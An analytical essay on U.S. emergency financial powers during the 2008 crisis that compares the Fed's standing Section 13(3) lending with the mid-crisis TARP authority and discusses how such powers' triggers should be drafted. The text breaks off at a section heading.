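# Standing emergency authority versus powers granted during a financial crisis

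## What emergency financial powers do, and which ones existed in 2007

Emergency financial powers let a government or its central bank support, insure or take over private financial firms during a crisis, on terms the law does not allow in ordinary times. A legislature can grant such a power in advance (a standing authority) or after a crisis has begun (a mid-crisis authority). The United States relied on both in 2008, when its financial system came close to collapse. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, made emergency loans under a clause that Congress had enacted in 1932. In October 2008, more than a year after the trouble started, Congress gave the Treasury a new $700 billion authority, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

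Officials also often stretch an old power to a use its drafters never had in mind. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018) note in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* that a government agency may do only what the law permits, unlike a private company, which may do whatever the law does not prohibit. They were the chief lawyers of the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, so they know the problem firsthand but also have their own decisions to defend. When no statute quite fits the emergency, officials can ask the legislature for a new one, but that takes time and a financial firm facing a run has very little of it, so they may reinterpret an existing one instead.

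### How a solvent firm can fail

A firm is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts. It is liquid if it can pay the debts due today with cash or with assets it can sell quickly for about what they are worth. Banks are normally solvent but only partly liquid, because they borrow from depositors who may want their money back at any moment and lend that money out for years. In *Liquidity Provision by the Federal Reserve*, a speech he gave as the Fed's chairman, Bernanke (2008) explained that banks don't hold more cash because it earns less than other investments, and that a society whose lenders hoarded cash could finance fewer long-term projects.

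A bank with $10 in cash, $90 in sound long-term loans and $90 of deposits is solvent, with $10 to spare. If depositors holding $50 ask for their money on the same day, the bank pays out its $10 in cash and has to raise another $40 by selling loans quickly. If buyers will pay only two-thirds of what the loans are worth, the bank must sell $60 of loans to get $40. It then has $30 of loans left and still owes $40. The depositors who ran are paid in full, but those who stayed can recover at most 75 cents on the dollar, even though the loans were sound.

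A depositor who understands this arithmetic will run on a healthy bank if she expects others to. Bernanke called such a loss of confidence "self-confirming". Economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled it formally in 1983 and shared the 2022 prize in economics with Bernanke for research on banks and crises. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) describes that research for general readers.

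Besides fearing that others will withdraw, creditors may run because they suspect the firm has lost money but cannot tell how much. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge discusses both explanations in *Guarantor of Last Resort* (2019) and adds that history suggests most runs begin when creditors have good reason to worry. The two kinds of run are hard to tell apart in a panic. Madigan, then head of the Fed's monetary affairs division, pointed out in *Bagehot's Dictum in Practice* (2009) that forced sales can deplete the capital of a firm that would have looked solvent in a calmer month. Illiquidity can therefore turn into insolvency, and officials have to judge within days whether a firm is illiquid or insolvent, sometimes without a usable market price.

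A firm without depositors can be exposed in the same way. An investment bank that holds long-dated securities and pays for them with overnight borrowing faces a run if its creditors decline to renew their loans.

### Lending, guaranteeing and injecting capital

The oldest remedy is a loan from the central bank against collateral, meaning pledged assets that the lender may keep if the borrower defaults. Central bankers trace the practice to the English writer Walter Bagehot and now summarize his 1873 advice as a rule: lend freely, to solvent firms, against good collateral, at a high rate of interest. Judge notes that economic historians cannot find that exact formula in Bagehot's book. In the example above, the central bank lends the $40 and takes some of the loans as security. The bank sells nothing, the loans mature at full value, and the bank repays everyone.

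Suppose instead that the loans had gone bad and were worth $70. The bank now has $80 of assets against $90 of debts. A secured loan of $40 pays off the depositors at the front of the queue, but the central bank then has first claim on what is left, and the depositors who stayed have $30 to cover the $40 they are owed. The loan has given depositors more reason to run. Judge takes this argument from the economists Charles Calomiris and Urooj Khan. It shows the limit of what a lender can do, because a secured loan calms creditors who fear that others will run but can frighten those who doubt the firm is solvent.

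A guarantee acts directly on creditors because the state promises to pay them if the firm does not. Creditors who believe the promise have no reason to care what the loans are worth or what anyone else is doing, which is why Judge thinks guarantees can stop a run whatever its cause. But a guarantee does not replace the missing $10 on the firm's balance sheet, and the taxpayer may have to cover it.

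New capital replaces the net worth a bank has lost. If the state pays $20 for new shares in the damaged bank, the bank has $100 of assets against $90 of debts, as it did before its losses. The public now owns part of the bank and loses money if more of the loans go bad. *Federal Reserve*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on emergency lending, makes the same distinction in discussing 2008: the Fed's loans suited firms that were short of cash, and Congress created TARP for firms whose net worth was gone.

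All of these remedies create moral hazard, the extra risk that firms and their creditors take because they expect a rescue. Bagehot's conditions limit it somewhat, since a firm that must be solvent, post good collateral and pay a high rate still has reasons to be careful. It is harder to attach such safeguards to guarantees. Judge proposes giving the Treasury Secretary a standing power to guarantee debts in a panic, with a two-year limit. In their reply, *FEMA for Finance*, the economists Cecchetti and Schoenholtz like the idea for shocks that start outside finance, such as war or cyber-terrorism. For ordinary financial trouble, they fear that the industry would exploit it and that politicians would treat it as a substitute for strict capital and liquidity rules.

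Judge replies that creditors will count on help with or without a statute, because a government cannot credibly promise to stand aside. That seems broadly right but overstated. A creditor who thinks a rescue is likely still has some reason to check on the borrower, but less if a statute already authorizes the rescue.

### Stigma, and an early case of stretching

A power can also fail because nobody wants to use it. The Fed lends to banks through its discount window, but banks avoid borrowing there because depositors and trading partners may take the loan as a sign that nobody else would lend. Economists call this stigma, and it gets worse in a crisis, when looking strong matters most. From August 2007 the Fed tried to make the window more attractive. By May 2008 it had cut the interest rate on these loans from one percentage point above its target rate to a quarter of a point above, and had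 extended the maximum term to 90 days. Bernanke said these changes had only some success.

In December 2007 the Fed began auctioning loans to banks through the Term Auction Facility, with a fixed amount of credit on offer at each auction. A bidder could not be sure of winning, and the money arrived with a delay, so a bid was poor evidence that a bank was desperate for cash. Between 52 and more than 90 banks took part in each of the first 11 auctions, and the Fed raised the size of a single auction from $20 billion to $75 billion. Madigan conceded that statistical studies had given no clear answer on how much the auctions calmed markets.

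The auction also raised a legal question. The Federal Reserve Act has the regional Reserve Banks set the lending rate, subject to review by the Board, but in an auction the bidders set it. The Fed's lawyers found a precedent in loans to small banks serving farmers and holiday resorts, for which the Board had long approved a formula instead of a specific rate. They reasoned that an auction with a minimum rate was also a formula. Alvarez and colleagues present this as plainly lawful. It was a modest stretch, since the Fed was still making secured loans to banks. The Treasury stretched its authority much further in September 2008, when it used a currency fund to guarantee money market funds.

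### What American officials held in 2007

Alvarez and colleagues describe the stock of powers at the start of the crisis as a short list, strongest where it dealt with banks.

| Power | Holder | Who could benefit | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount window | Federal Reserve | Banks and other deposit-takers | Secured loans at any time |
| Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act | Federal Reserve | Any individual, partnership or corporation | Secured loans in "unusual and exigent" circumstances |
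| Deposit insurance | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Depositors, up to $100,000 | A permanent guarantee |
| Bank resolution, with the systemic risk exception | FDIC | Failing banks and their creditors | Winding up a bank by the cheapest method, or by a dearer one if the cheapest would endanger the system |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund, about $50 billion | Treasury Secretary | No defined group; Congress created it for currency operations | Spending at the Secretary's discretion, within the fund's purposes |

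The President could also close every bank in the country by declaring a bank holiday, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could halt trading on the stock exchanges, but neither step would provide money to a failing firm.

No U.S. agency had the power to inject capital into a financial firm, even an ordinary bank, or to buy its bad assets, although governments in Britain, France and Switzerland could. U.S. agencies also could not wind down a failing firm that was not a bank. The FDIC could take over a small-town lender and close it in an orderly way, but it had no such authority over an investment bank or an insurance group many times the size.

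Banks could not fill that gap either by borrowing from the discount window and passing the money on to their non-bank affiliates, because federal law limits how much they may pass on. Until October 2008, the government's only tool for a troubled non-bank was therefore a secured loan under Section 13(3).

### Section 13(3) before 2008

Congress first granted this standing power during a crisis. In July 1932, near the bottom of the Depression, it passed a relief bill that would have let a government lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, make loans to any person. Charles Hamlin, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, thought the power belonged with the Fed if it belonged anywhere. He telephoned Senator Carter Glass on 9 July without telling his colleagues, a call that Sastry (2018) reconstructs from the Board's minutes in *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve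 Act*. President Hoover vetoed the relief bill two days later. Glass put a version of Hamlin's idea into the replacement bill, which both houses had passed by 16 July. The other Board members protested that they had no time to study it.

The Senate had limited the clause to two years. Glass wrote to Hamlin that he accepted the limit "with the fixed purpose to make it permanent later", and he removed the limit when the two houses reconciled their texts. The clause was therefore still in force when the Fed used it in 2008.

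The clause had little effect for a long time. By 1936 the Reserve Banks had made 123 loans under it, worth about $1.5 million in all. More than a third of that went to two borrowers, a typewriter manufacturer ($300,000) and a vegetable grower ($250,000). Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* attributes the low total to the high interest rate and to laws of 1933 and 1934 that gave borrowers better terms elsewhere.

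The Board had also read its new power narrowly. It accepted only the short-term commercial paper that member banks could already bring to the Fed, plus loans backed by government debt. It also decided that "corporation" did not cover banks outside the Federal Reserve System. President Roosevelt's secretary asked the Board to reconsider in March 1933, and it declined.

In 1966 the Board opened Section 13(3) lending to savings banks and other lenders outside the System, which were under strain. It had interpreted the section in 1933 as excluding such firms, and Congress had not amended the relevant wording. The Board opened the lending to them again in 1969, but none borrowed either time.

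Congress made one important amendment to the clause. The original covered only paper that financed farming, industry or commerce, so the Fed could not have lent on a securities firm's promise to pay, which financed none of these. After the stock market crash of October 1987, Senator Chris Dodd proposed removing the restriction so that the Fed could make secured loans to securities firms when "the overall financial system threatens to collapse". The change became law in December 1991, as part of a statute whose main purpose was to shrink the government's safety net for banks.

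A few specialists paid attention to the emergency lending clause. The economist Anna Schwartz predicted "expanded misuse of the discount window", according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Lender of More Than Last Resort* (2002). After the September 2001 attacks, one research group suggested emergency loans for the airlines, but the Fed made none. The Minneapolis Fed article recorded three opinions of the clause as it then stood: "a harmless anachronism", "a useful insurance policy" and "a ticking time bomb of political chicanery".

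By then the Fed had gone more than sixty years without lending to a non-bank under Section 13(3), and by March 2008 it had gone more than seventy. The power still worked when the Fed used it, and credit under it peaked at $710 billion that November. This is good evidence that a standing authority can remain usable after long disuse, though this one did so partly because Congress had amended it in 1991. Under the 1932 wording, a loan to an investment bank on its own note would have conflicted with the rule about commercial paper. Sastry concludes that the framers meant to help businesses and farmers who could not get bank credit, and did not have rescuing financiers in mind. The phrase "any individual, partnership, or corporation" was broad enough to cover financial firms anyway.

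The clause had also not kept up with changes in the financial system. By 2007 non-banks rivalled banks as a source of credit, and investment banks had come to resemble banks, funding hard-to-sell assets with very short-term borrowing. Bernanke said that until the crisis, people had believed such firms were not especially vulnerable to runs, because their lenders held collateral. Other central banks had less need to adapt. The European Central Bank, for example, already lent to a wide range of firms against a wide range of collateral, and could handle much of the strain with its regular tools.

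Section 13(3) also allowed only loans. It set no minimum for collateral, requiring only that the loan be "secured to the satisfaction" of the lending Reserve Bank. The Fed's lawyers took this to mean that the Reserve Bank must reasonably expect full repayment, because money lent without that expectation is partly a gift. Judge doubts that the Fed was this strict in practice, given the uncertain assets it accepted in 2008. On the lawyers' reading, the Fed could not help a non-bank that had lost its capital and run out of good collateral. That left bankruptcy, where a court considers the firm's creditors but not the failure's effects on everyone else.

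## Acting at once or asking first: the record of autumn 2008

Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008. The Fed's lawyers had concluded that Lehman lacked the collateral for a rescue loan under Section 13(3), though critics still dispute that judgment. Over the next six weeks, American officials responded to the panic with powers they already held and with one they had to request from Congress. The dates allow a rough comparison of how quickly each kind worked.

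| Date (2008) | Event | Authority | Days since Lehman failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Fed agrees to lend AIG up to $85 billion | Standing | 1 |
| 19 September | Treasury guarantees money market funds | Standing | 4 |
| 20 September | Treasury sets out its TARP proposal | Mid-crisis | 5 |
| 29 September | House rejects the bill, 205 to 228 | Mid-crisis | 14 |
| 1 October | Senate passes an amended bill, 74 to 25 | Mid-crisis | 16 |
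| 3 October | House passes it, 263 to 171, and President Bush signs it | Mid-crisis | 18 |
| 13 October | Treasury announces that it will buy bank shares | Mid-crisis | 28 |
| 28 October | Treasury pays out the first capital | Mid-crisis | 43 |

TARP first delivered money 38 days after it was proposed. Congress accounts for only the first 13 of those days, by the end of which the bill was law. Another 25 days passed after the President signed it, including ten before the Treasury announced how it would use the money.

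Announcement dates are probably fairer to compare than payment dates, since a credible promise can stop a run before any cash arrives. The Fed announced its loan one day after Lehman failed, and the Treasury announced its guarantee after four days. The Treasury and Congress together took 28 days to announce a capital plan.

Thirteen days is quick for a legislature. In July, Congress had taken 17 days to grant powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge government-sponsored mortgage companies. But the thirteen days began months after Treasury staff listed capital injections among their options in a spring memo. Swagel (2009), who helped write the memo, recalls in *The Financial Crisis* that the staff saw no prospect of Congress agreeing.

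### What officials did without asking

A unit of the insurance group AIG had sold more than $400 billion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer when a bond or loan defaults. Lehman's failure made heavy payouts look more likely, and AIG's short-term lenders withdrew. Mishkin (2010), who had been on the Fed's Board in the summer of 2008, recalls in *Over the Cliff* that nobody mentioned AIG when regulators and academics discussed which firms needed special attention. Section 13(3) covered any corporation, including AIG. If Congress had instead limited emergency lending to a list of dangerous firms drawn up in advance, the list would probably have left out AIG.

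The Fed announced the loan at 9 p.m. on 16 September. AIG could borrow up to $85 billion for two years, at 8.5 percentage points above Libor, the rate at which large banks lend to one another (Federal Reserve, 2008). AIG pledged all its assets, including its shares in nearly all of its regulated subsidiaries, and gave the government a 79.9 percent stake in the company. AIG shareholders later sued over that stake and lost. According to Alvarez and colleagues, no other rescue transaction led to a legal challenge.

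The loan kept AIG alive but left it deep in debt. On 8 October the Federal Reserve offered up to $37.8 billion more in cash, in exchange for securities owned by AIG's insurance subsidiaries. The Fed also lowered the interest rate on the original loan, because rating agencies feared that AIG could not service it. On 10 November the Treasury announced that it would use TARP to buy AIG's preferred stock. The Fed's standing power had kept AIG operating for eight weeks before the Treasury used its new power to supply the capital the company lacked.

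The Treasury's guarantee of money market funds required a bolder reading of the law. These funds invest savers' money in short-term debt and promise to redeem each share for $1. One of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could no longer pay $1 a share after Lehman's bankruptcy. Its customers rushed to withdraw their money on 16 September, and the run spread to other funds. In an earlier draft of his paper, Swagel puts net withdrawals from all money market funds at $200 billion between 5 and 19 September, more than 7 percent of their assets.

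Funds that feared withdrawals hoarded cash and stopped buying commercial paper, the short-term debt that many companies use to pay their running costs. The overnight rate on one common type rose from 2.4 percent on Friday 12 September to 5.7 percent the following Wednesday.

On 19 September the Treasury promised to cover money market funds' losses in return for a premium. The only money it could pledge was in its currency fund, the Exchange Stabilization Fund. It reasoned that forced sales by money market funds would hurt the American economy and push down the dollar, so stopping the run served the currency fund's purpose. Alvarez and colleagues call this "novel and creative" but well within the Secretary's discretion. Two weeks later Congress banned the Treasury from using the currency fund for such a guarantee again.

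The Treasury's guarantee was much larger than the money behind it. By Swagel's figures, the money market funds held a little under $3 trillion, so the Treasury's $50 billion could absorb losses of roughly 2 percent. That would be enough for a panic over sound assets, but not for widespread defaults. Alvarez and colleagues credit the guarantee with stopping the run. They are probably right, but on the same day the Fed promised to lend against the funds' assets, and Paulson announced he would ask Congress for a much bigger rescue.

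Section 13(3) also proved more flexible than its text suggests. Before 2008 the Fed had lent under it to one borrower at a time. During the crisis it set up broad-based facilities, which are lending programs open to a class of borrowers, and hundreds of firms used them. The act required someone to endorse or secure every loan, but one program financed commercial paper, which companies often issue without collateral. The Fed's lawyers got around the requirement by charging participants fees and treating the pooled fees as insurance against default.

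### What the request to Congress bought

By late September the Fed had injected huge sums, but credit markets were still frozen. According to the Joint Economic Committee's *Financial Meltdown and Policy Response* (2008), a paper from the committee's Republican side, Bernanke and Paulson had decided that their ad hoc approach was not working. A secured loan could not fix insolvency, and Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, note that the shares of some of the largest banks had fallen so far that investors seemed to think the banks might be insolvent.

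Paulson announced on Friday 19 September that he would go to Congress, and the Treasury Department's *Fact Sheet* (2008) on the proposed authority is dated the next day. The draft bill was less than three pages long. It would have let the Treasury spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets, and it had no provision for oversight.

Asking Congress brought in more money, though the difference is smaller than it looks. The Fed's Section 13(3) credit peaked at $710 billion, slightly above TARP's ceiling, without a new statute. The gain was far greater for the Treasury, since TARP was fourteen times the size of the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The larger change was in how officials could use the money. For the first time, they could put capital into any kind of private financial firm.

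They did so mainly through the Capital Purchase Program. On 14 October nine large institutions, which held 55 percent of American banks' assets, agreed to take $125 billion, reportedly under pressure from the Treasury. By the end of 2009 the program had put $205 billion into 707 institutions. In return the government received preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares for dividends. The stock paid 5 percent a year, rising to 9 percent after five years. The government also received warrants, rights to buy ordinary shares later at a set price, so that taxpayers would gain if the banks recovered.

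The new capital also made an older power more useful. That October, the FDIC began guaranteeing newly issued bank debt under authority it already had. In *Legal, Political and Institutional Constraints on the Financial Crisis Policy Response* (2015), Swagel credits the capital injections with making those guarantees easier to provide. This makes sense because shareholders' capital absorbs losses before a guarantor has to pay.

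Congress also put the spending under the supervision of a new special inspector general, a new Congressional Oversight Panel, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The act limited executives' pay at firms that took the money and required the government's budget offices to estimate the subsidy with an allowance for market risk, which official accounts usually leave out. The Fed, by contrast, had explained its $85 billion commitment to AIG in a five-paragraph press release.

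How far the public really consented is harder to judge. Calomiris and Khan point out that the congressional hearings dealt only with Paulson's proposal and Congress invited no independent witnesses with other ideas, even though Senator Charles Schumer had already suggested buying preferred stock. Members then voted for what most understood as a plan to buy mortgage assets, and within two weeks the Treasury was buying bank shares instead. The Government Accountability Office described some members' reaction as a "backlash".

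### What it cost to ask

The House rejected the bill on 29 September (*Month of madness ends with bail-out rejection*, 2008). The Dow Jones index fell 778 points that day, its largest one-day drop in points up to then, according to CNNMoney's *The crisis* (2008). The Senate then added tax breaks, including one for makers of wooden toy arrows, and raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000. CNNMoney's *Friday, Oct. 3* (2008) credits these changes and White House lobbying with winning over enough members on both sides to pass the bill.

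Calomiris and Khan think the fall in share prices also weakened some of the resistance to the bill. If so, the crash helped to pass it by showing legislators what investors thought of the measure.

The panic continued after the bill passed. By Mishkin's account, the week that began on 6 October was the worst for share prices in American history. He thinks the flimsy proposal and the failed vote had already convinced investors that the government could not manage the crisis.

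Congress had also written the law around a plan that the Treasury soon dropped. Some observers have wondered whether Paulson wanted to inject capital all along and hid it. Swagel denies this and says the Treasury did intend to buy illiquid securities until the crisis deepened.

Calomiris and Khan explain why the act made that so difficult. Nobody could establish a fair price for assets that had almost stopped trading. Once it owned mortgages, the Treasury would also have had to help homeowners as much as possible while protecting taxpayers, and the act gave it no way to rank those aims. It could have insured the assets instead, but the premium had to cover the full cost of the risk, which would have left no room for a subsidy. Buying preferred stock avoided all these problems.

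TARP's most successful program was legal because the act's definition of a troubled asset included any financial instrument whose purchase the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, judged necessary for financial stability. Alvarez and colleagues consider the legal basis beyond doubt. Calomiris and Khan find the authority hard to spot in the statute and say it was included "almost as an afterthought". The program therefore depended on broad wording, just as the rescue of AIG did. If Congress had authorized only the purchase of mortgage assets, Paulson would have had to go back for a second vote during the worst week of the crash.

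### Whether the capital was worth the money

Veronesi and Zingales (2010), in *Paulson's gift*, estimated the plan's effect from market prices around the holiday weekend that ended on 13 October. They calculated how much the big banks' shares and debt rose in value and compared that increase with the taxpayer subsidy. For example, if the government pays $125 billion for stock that private investors would value at $100 billion, the subsidy is $25 billion.

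"Paulson's Gift," by Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales, estimates that the October 2008 bank rescue raised the value of the banks' shares and debt by $130 billion and cost taxpayers $21 billion to $44 billion, for a net benefit of $86 billion to $109 billion. Veronesi and Zingales attribute the net benefit to a lower risk of bankruptcy, which they estimate would have destroyed 22 percent of a bank's value. Bondholders of the three former investment banks were among those who gained the most.

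Veronesi and Zingales's first draft, from December 2008, was much less favorable to the plan. They estimated a gain of $109 billion and a cost to taxpayers of $112 billion to $135 billion, so the plan created no value in the banking sector. The published version deserves more weight, but its cost estimate was $91 billion lower, so a reader should be wary of any exact figure. The draft does support Paulson's decision to switch plans, because it estimated that only his original plan would have cost taxpayers more than the one he adopted.

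The study cannot isolate the effect of TARP either. The FDIC's debt guarantee, which rested on standing authority, was announced alongside the capital plan, and other governments were taking similar steps at about the same time. Part of the $130 billion is due to these other measures.

The government's own financial results look better still. In 2013 the Treasury estimated that it would gain about $16 billion from the Capital Purchase Program. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the Fed earned more than $30 billion on its Section 13(3) credit, over half of it from AIG, and that borrowers repaid everything with interest. That success was partly due to TARP, whose capital helped keep AIG in business.

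The Treasury's eventual profit does not prove that its terms were fair, since a private investor would have charged for the risk. In September 2008 Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, put $5 billion into Goldman Sachs, and by March 2013 it had made about $3.7 billion, a return of 74 percent. The Treasury made about 8 percent on the $205 billion it invested. The comparison favors Berkshire, which picked one strong bank while the Treasury backed hundreds, some of them weak, but the gap still suggests that the Treasury charged too little.

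In Chicago Booth's *Paulson's Gift*, Zingales calls the terms "very friendly to banks" and worries that the plan strengthened the belief that banks are too big to fail. Calomiris and Khan also cite the harm from public resentment and evidence of corruption in how officials administered the money. They conclude that the total social cost and benefit remain hard to measure, and suggest designing a bank assistance program in advance, when there is time to think and less political pressure.

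### Taylor's case against the rescuers

The economist John Taylor argues in *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses* (2009) that officials made the panic worse by intervening unpredictably. He does not accept that the problem was a shortage of power.

Taylor's main evidence is a chart of the gap between three-month Libor and the rate markets expected the Fed to maintain over the same three months. This measure removes expected changes in the Fed's rate, so a wide gap mostly means banks doubt one another or are short of cash. The gap was about 0.1 percentage points before the crisis and generally between 0.5 and 1 point during its first year. It rose in the week after Lehman failed, though Taylor considers the rise not far out of line with the previous year. The steep climb began after 23 September, when Bernanke and Paulson defended their proposal before hostile senators. Three weeks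 later the gap had reached about 3.5 points.

Taylor infers that the request for TARP frightened markets more than Lehman's failure did. The government had protected the creditors of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March. It then let Lehman fail and rescued AIG a day later, without ever stating a rule explaining the difference. The short draft bill and the poor answers at the hearing convinced investors that there was no plan. Of the securities firms and banks surveyed that November, 94 percent said TARP lacked clarity about its operations. In *Causes of the Financial Crisis and the Slow Recovery* (2014), Taylor uses share prices to make the same case. The S&P 500 index lost 28 percent between the first TARP announcement on 19 September and the capital plan of 13 October. However, the capital plan did not mark the bottom, because the index fell to new lows that November.

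Ferguson and Johnson (2010) call the evidence for this view "breathtakingly thin" because it consists of variations on a single picture. Other measures of stress moved earlier. Mishkin uses the gap between Libor and the Treasury bill rate, which widened from about 1 percentage point in the week before Lehman's failure to more than 3 points on 17 September, six days before the hearing. It then narrowed by a point before climbing past 4.5 points by 10 October. The gap also widens when investors rush into the safety of government debt and push down the Treasury bill rate, but such a rush is part of what people mean by a panic. The run on money market funds had also started before the hearing.

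Taylor's chart is also consistent with the rescuers having helped. The guarantee and the promise of a large rescue on 19 September may have held the gap down for a few days, until investors began to doubt that Congress would approve the rescue. Other bad news could also have moved the gap. On 25 September regulators closed Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history. Taylor describes his research as preliminary.

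Taylor's narrower claim, that the botched request did serious damage, is more convincing. Mishkin gives more weight than Taylor to the events of the week Lehman failed, but he considers the struggle over TARP at least as important as the bankruptcy in turning an American mortgage crisis into a global one. If both are right, asking Congress in the middle of the panic was harmful as well as slow.

Taylor's remedy still requires officials to have powers before a crisis. In July 2008 he urged the Treasury and the Fed to publish rules for exceptional help to financial firms, as the International Monetary Fund had done for countries in 2003. He wanted limits that creditors could read in advance, and officials can apply such rules in a crisis only if they already have the authority to act.

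### How much one crisis can prove about cause

Even if Paulson had held a standing power to buy bank shares on 15 September, he might not have used it. The Treasury wanted to buy mortgage assets at that point, and even after the new law passed, it took ten days to announce a different plan. Some of the delay came from choosing the remedy, and permission granted years earlier would not necessarily have made that choice faster.

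Mishkin raises a similar doubt about Lehman. If the Fed had helped the British bank Barclays to buy it, Lehman's losses might have brought down Barclays later, and AIG's swaps would have come due anyway. He suspects the financial system was by then so fragile that another failure could have set off the same collapse.

The House vote of 29 September comes closest to a test of how much the missing power mattered. Share prices plunged when the bill failed, which suggests that investors wanted it to pass. But prices fell even further in the week after it became law. One sequence of events is not enough to show whether investors had lost faith in asset purchases, the bill had come too late, or news from Europe's banks had outweighed its effect.

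The outcomes are also hard to compare because the Fed had the easier problem. It lent to firms that could offer collateral, as the law required, while the Treasury, acting after four more weeks of losses, used TARP for firms that were short of capital. This difference partly explains the Fed's better repayment record.

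## Writing the trigger, the approvals and the expiry date

Anyone drafting a standing emergency power has to decide when officials may use it, who must approve its use, and when it expires. Section 13(3) is the best American evidence on these choices, because in 2008 the Fed lent hundreds of billions of dollars under wording that dated mostly from 1932.

### The trigger

In 2008 the clause set two conditions for a loan besides collateral. The Fed's Board had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", and the lending Reserve Bank had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.

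The finding about circumstances concerns the whole economy. Alvarez and colleagues note that in 1932 nobody expected the Board to repeat the finding for each borrower. President Hoover declared that the circumstances qualified and urged the Fed to start lending widely at once. In 2008 the Fed supported each of its broad lending programs with statistics and market reports showing that a particular market was shrinking or under extraordinary stress. Officials can meet such a test early in a panic, but it restrains them very little because the people who want to lend decide whether the condition holds. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the restrictions in Section 13(3) placed few limits on the Fed's actions that year.

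The requirement to show that other credit is unavailable keeps the Fed from displacing private lenders. But it tends to delay help, because a firm can't prove that nobody will lend to it until lenders have refused. Until then, the firm pays departing creditors by selling assets, and forced sales use up its capital.

The bank in the earlier example has $10 in cash, $90 of sound loans and $90 of deposits, and it can sell its loans quickly only for two-thirds of their value. By the time depositors have withdrawn $30, the bank has spent its cash and sold $30 of loans for $20. It has $60 of loans left against $60 of deposits, so its $10 of capital is gone. A central bank that lends at the start of the run saves a solvent bank, but if it waits for proof that private lenders have refused, the bank may have no capital left by the time it lends.

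The investment bank Bear Stearns came to the Fed very late. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*, financial conditions had worsened markedly since mid-January 2008, but Bear's managers did not call until the evening of Thursday 13 March. They expected many of their short-term lenders to pull out the next day and saw no chance of finding private money before markets opened. AIG also got its loan only after the Fed and the Treasury had encouraged other institutions to fund it and those institutions had declined.

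Neither case proves that the statute caused the delay. A firm that asks for help risks starting the run it fears, so Bear's managers might have waited just as long under a looser rule.

The Fed has read the requirement generously. In March 2008 it opened a lending program for primary dealers, the large securities firms that trade directly with it. Its minutes recorded only that dealers "might have difficulty obtaining necessary financing" elsewhere, as Swanson reported in *Fed Minutes Says Bear Stearns Actions, Primary Lending Facility Necessary*. For its other programs, the Fed relied on signs that credit was becoming scarcer or more expensive across a market. Congress kept the requirement in 2010, and a 2015 Fed regulation lets Reserve Banks meet it with evidence about market conditions or the borrower's certification. In practice, the Fed now applies something close to a test of market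 conditions. A drafter who copied the wording for another agency could not count on the same generous reading, especially if that agency's lawyers expected a lawsuit.

The requirement does help officials decide when to stop. As evidence accumulated that a market could manage without the Fed, the Fed set a closing date for the program. Pricing can also help end a program, without the wait for evidence. The Fed charged more than borrowers would pay in normal times, which gave them a reason to stop borrowing from it as private credit returned.

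In 2010 Congress used a different trigger for FDIC guarantees of bank debt. The U.S. Code requires a written evaluation of the evidence that a "liquidity event" exists, that inaction would seriously harm financial stability or the economy, and that the guarantees are needed. The statute defines a liquidity event by market conditions, such as an exceptional drop in firms' ability to sell assets without a steep discount. Officials can observe such a drop before lenders have turned any particular firm away, so they should be able to act sooner than if they had to prove a refusal. Critics also have more to check than they do under "unusual and exigent".

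### Setting tests while markets are calm

The Fed also has a powerful crisis tool with no trigger. It may buy Treasury securities, the federal government's debt, at any time as part of ordinary monetary policy. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, investors who needed cash sold Treasuries faster than dealers could handle. The Fed promised to buy "in the amounts needed", and its purchases of Treasuries and mortgage securities grew to more than $100 billion a day, according to *The Federal Reserve's Market Functioning Purchases* (Fleming, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

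In their IMF article *Safeguarding the Treasury Market*, the economists Kashyap and Stein (2026) argue for better-targeted interventions rather than more frequent ones. They write that the Fed bought roughly $1.6 trillion of Treasuries within a few weeks and got the market working again. They object that the purchases looked like another round of quantitative easing, the large-scale bond buying that central banks use to stimulate the economy. Investors could not easily tell a market rescue from a change in monetary policy.

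In a speech at the Brookings Institution on 17 November, *Lessons from a Burning River* (2026), Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack discussed how the Fed should prepare to intervene in the Treasury market. Under her proposed trigger, the Fed would step in only if a disruption threatens the wider economy and the Fed is able to ease it, according to EconoTimes' *Hammack Urges Two Tests Before Fed Treasury Intervention* (2026). Price swings that reflect economic fundamentals would not qualify, even if trading had become difficult. She also suggested a separate portfolio for the Fed's purchases, so that the public could see their purpose, as the Chinese news site Eastmoney's *克利夫兰联储行长提议制定美国国债市场干预原则* (2026) reported.

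Hammack wants officials to agree on the tests while markets are stable, so that they have a fixed standard for judging the next disruption. Other speakers at the event also urged preparing during calm periods, according to the summary in Brookings' *Strengthening the resilience and liquidity of the US Treasury market* (2026). The argument is good because, in a panic, officials face the consequences of doing too little within days, while the consequences of doing too much come later and fall on other people. A cautious official can cite a standard written beforehand to justify restraint.

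It may not hold firmly, however. Chavaz, Schrimpf and Smets (2026), in *Central banks as buyers of last resort*, studied almost 100 asset purchase programs that 22 central banks had launched over 25 years. They classed about two-thirds as clearly meant to repair a market. Even at launch, many of these were looser than the ideal of a temporary, targeted backstop, especially those for government bonds. They attribute this to the difficulty officials have in judging how much of a price fall is dysfunction when a market seizes up just as the economy turns bad, as in March 2020.

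Hammack's tests depend on that diagnosis. They would be Fed policy, not law, so a later committee could easily drop them. Still, her requirement that the Fed be able to ease the disruption is a useful addition, because Section 13(3) does not require the Fed to consider whether a loan is likely to work.

### Who must agree

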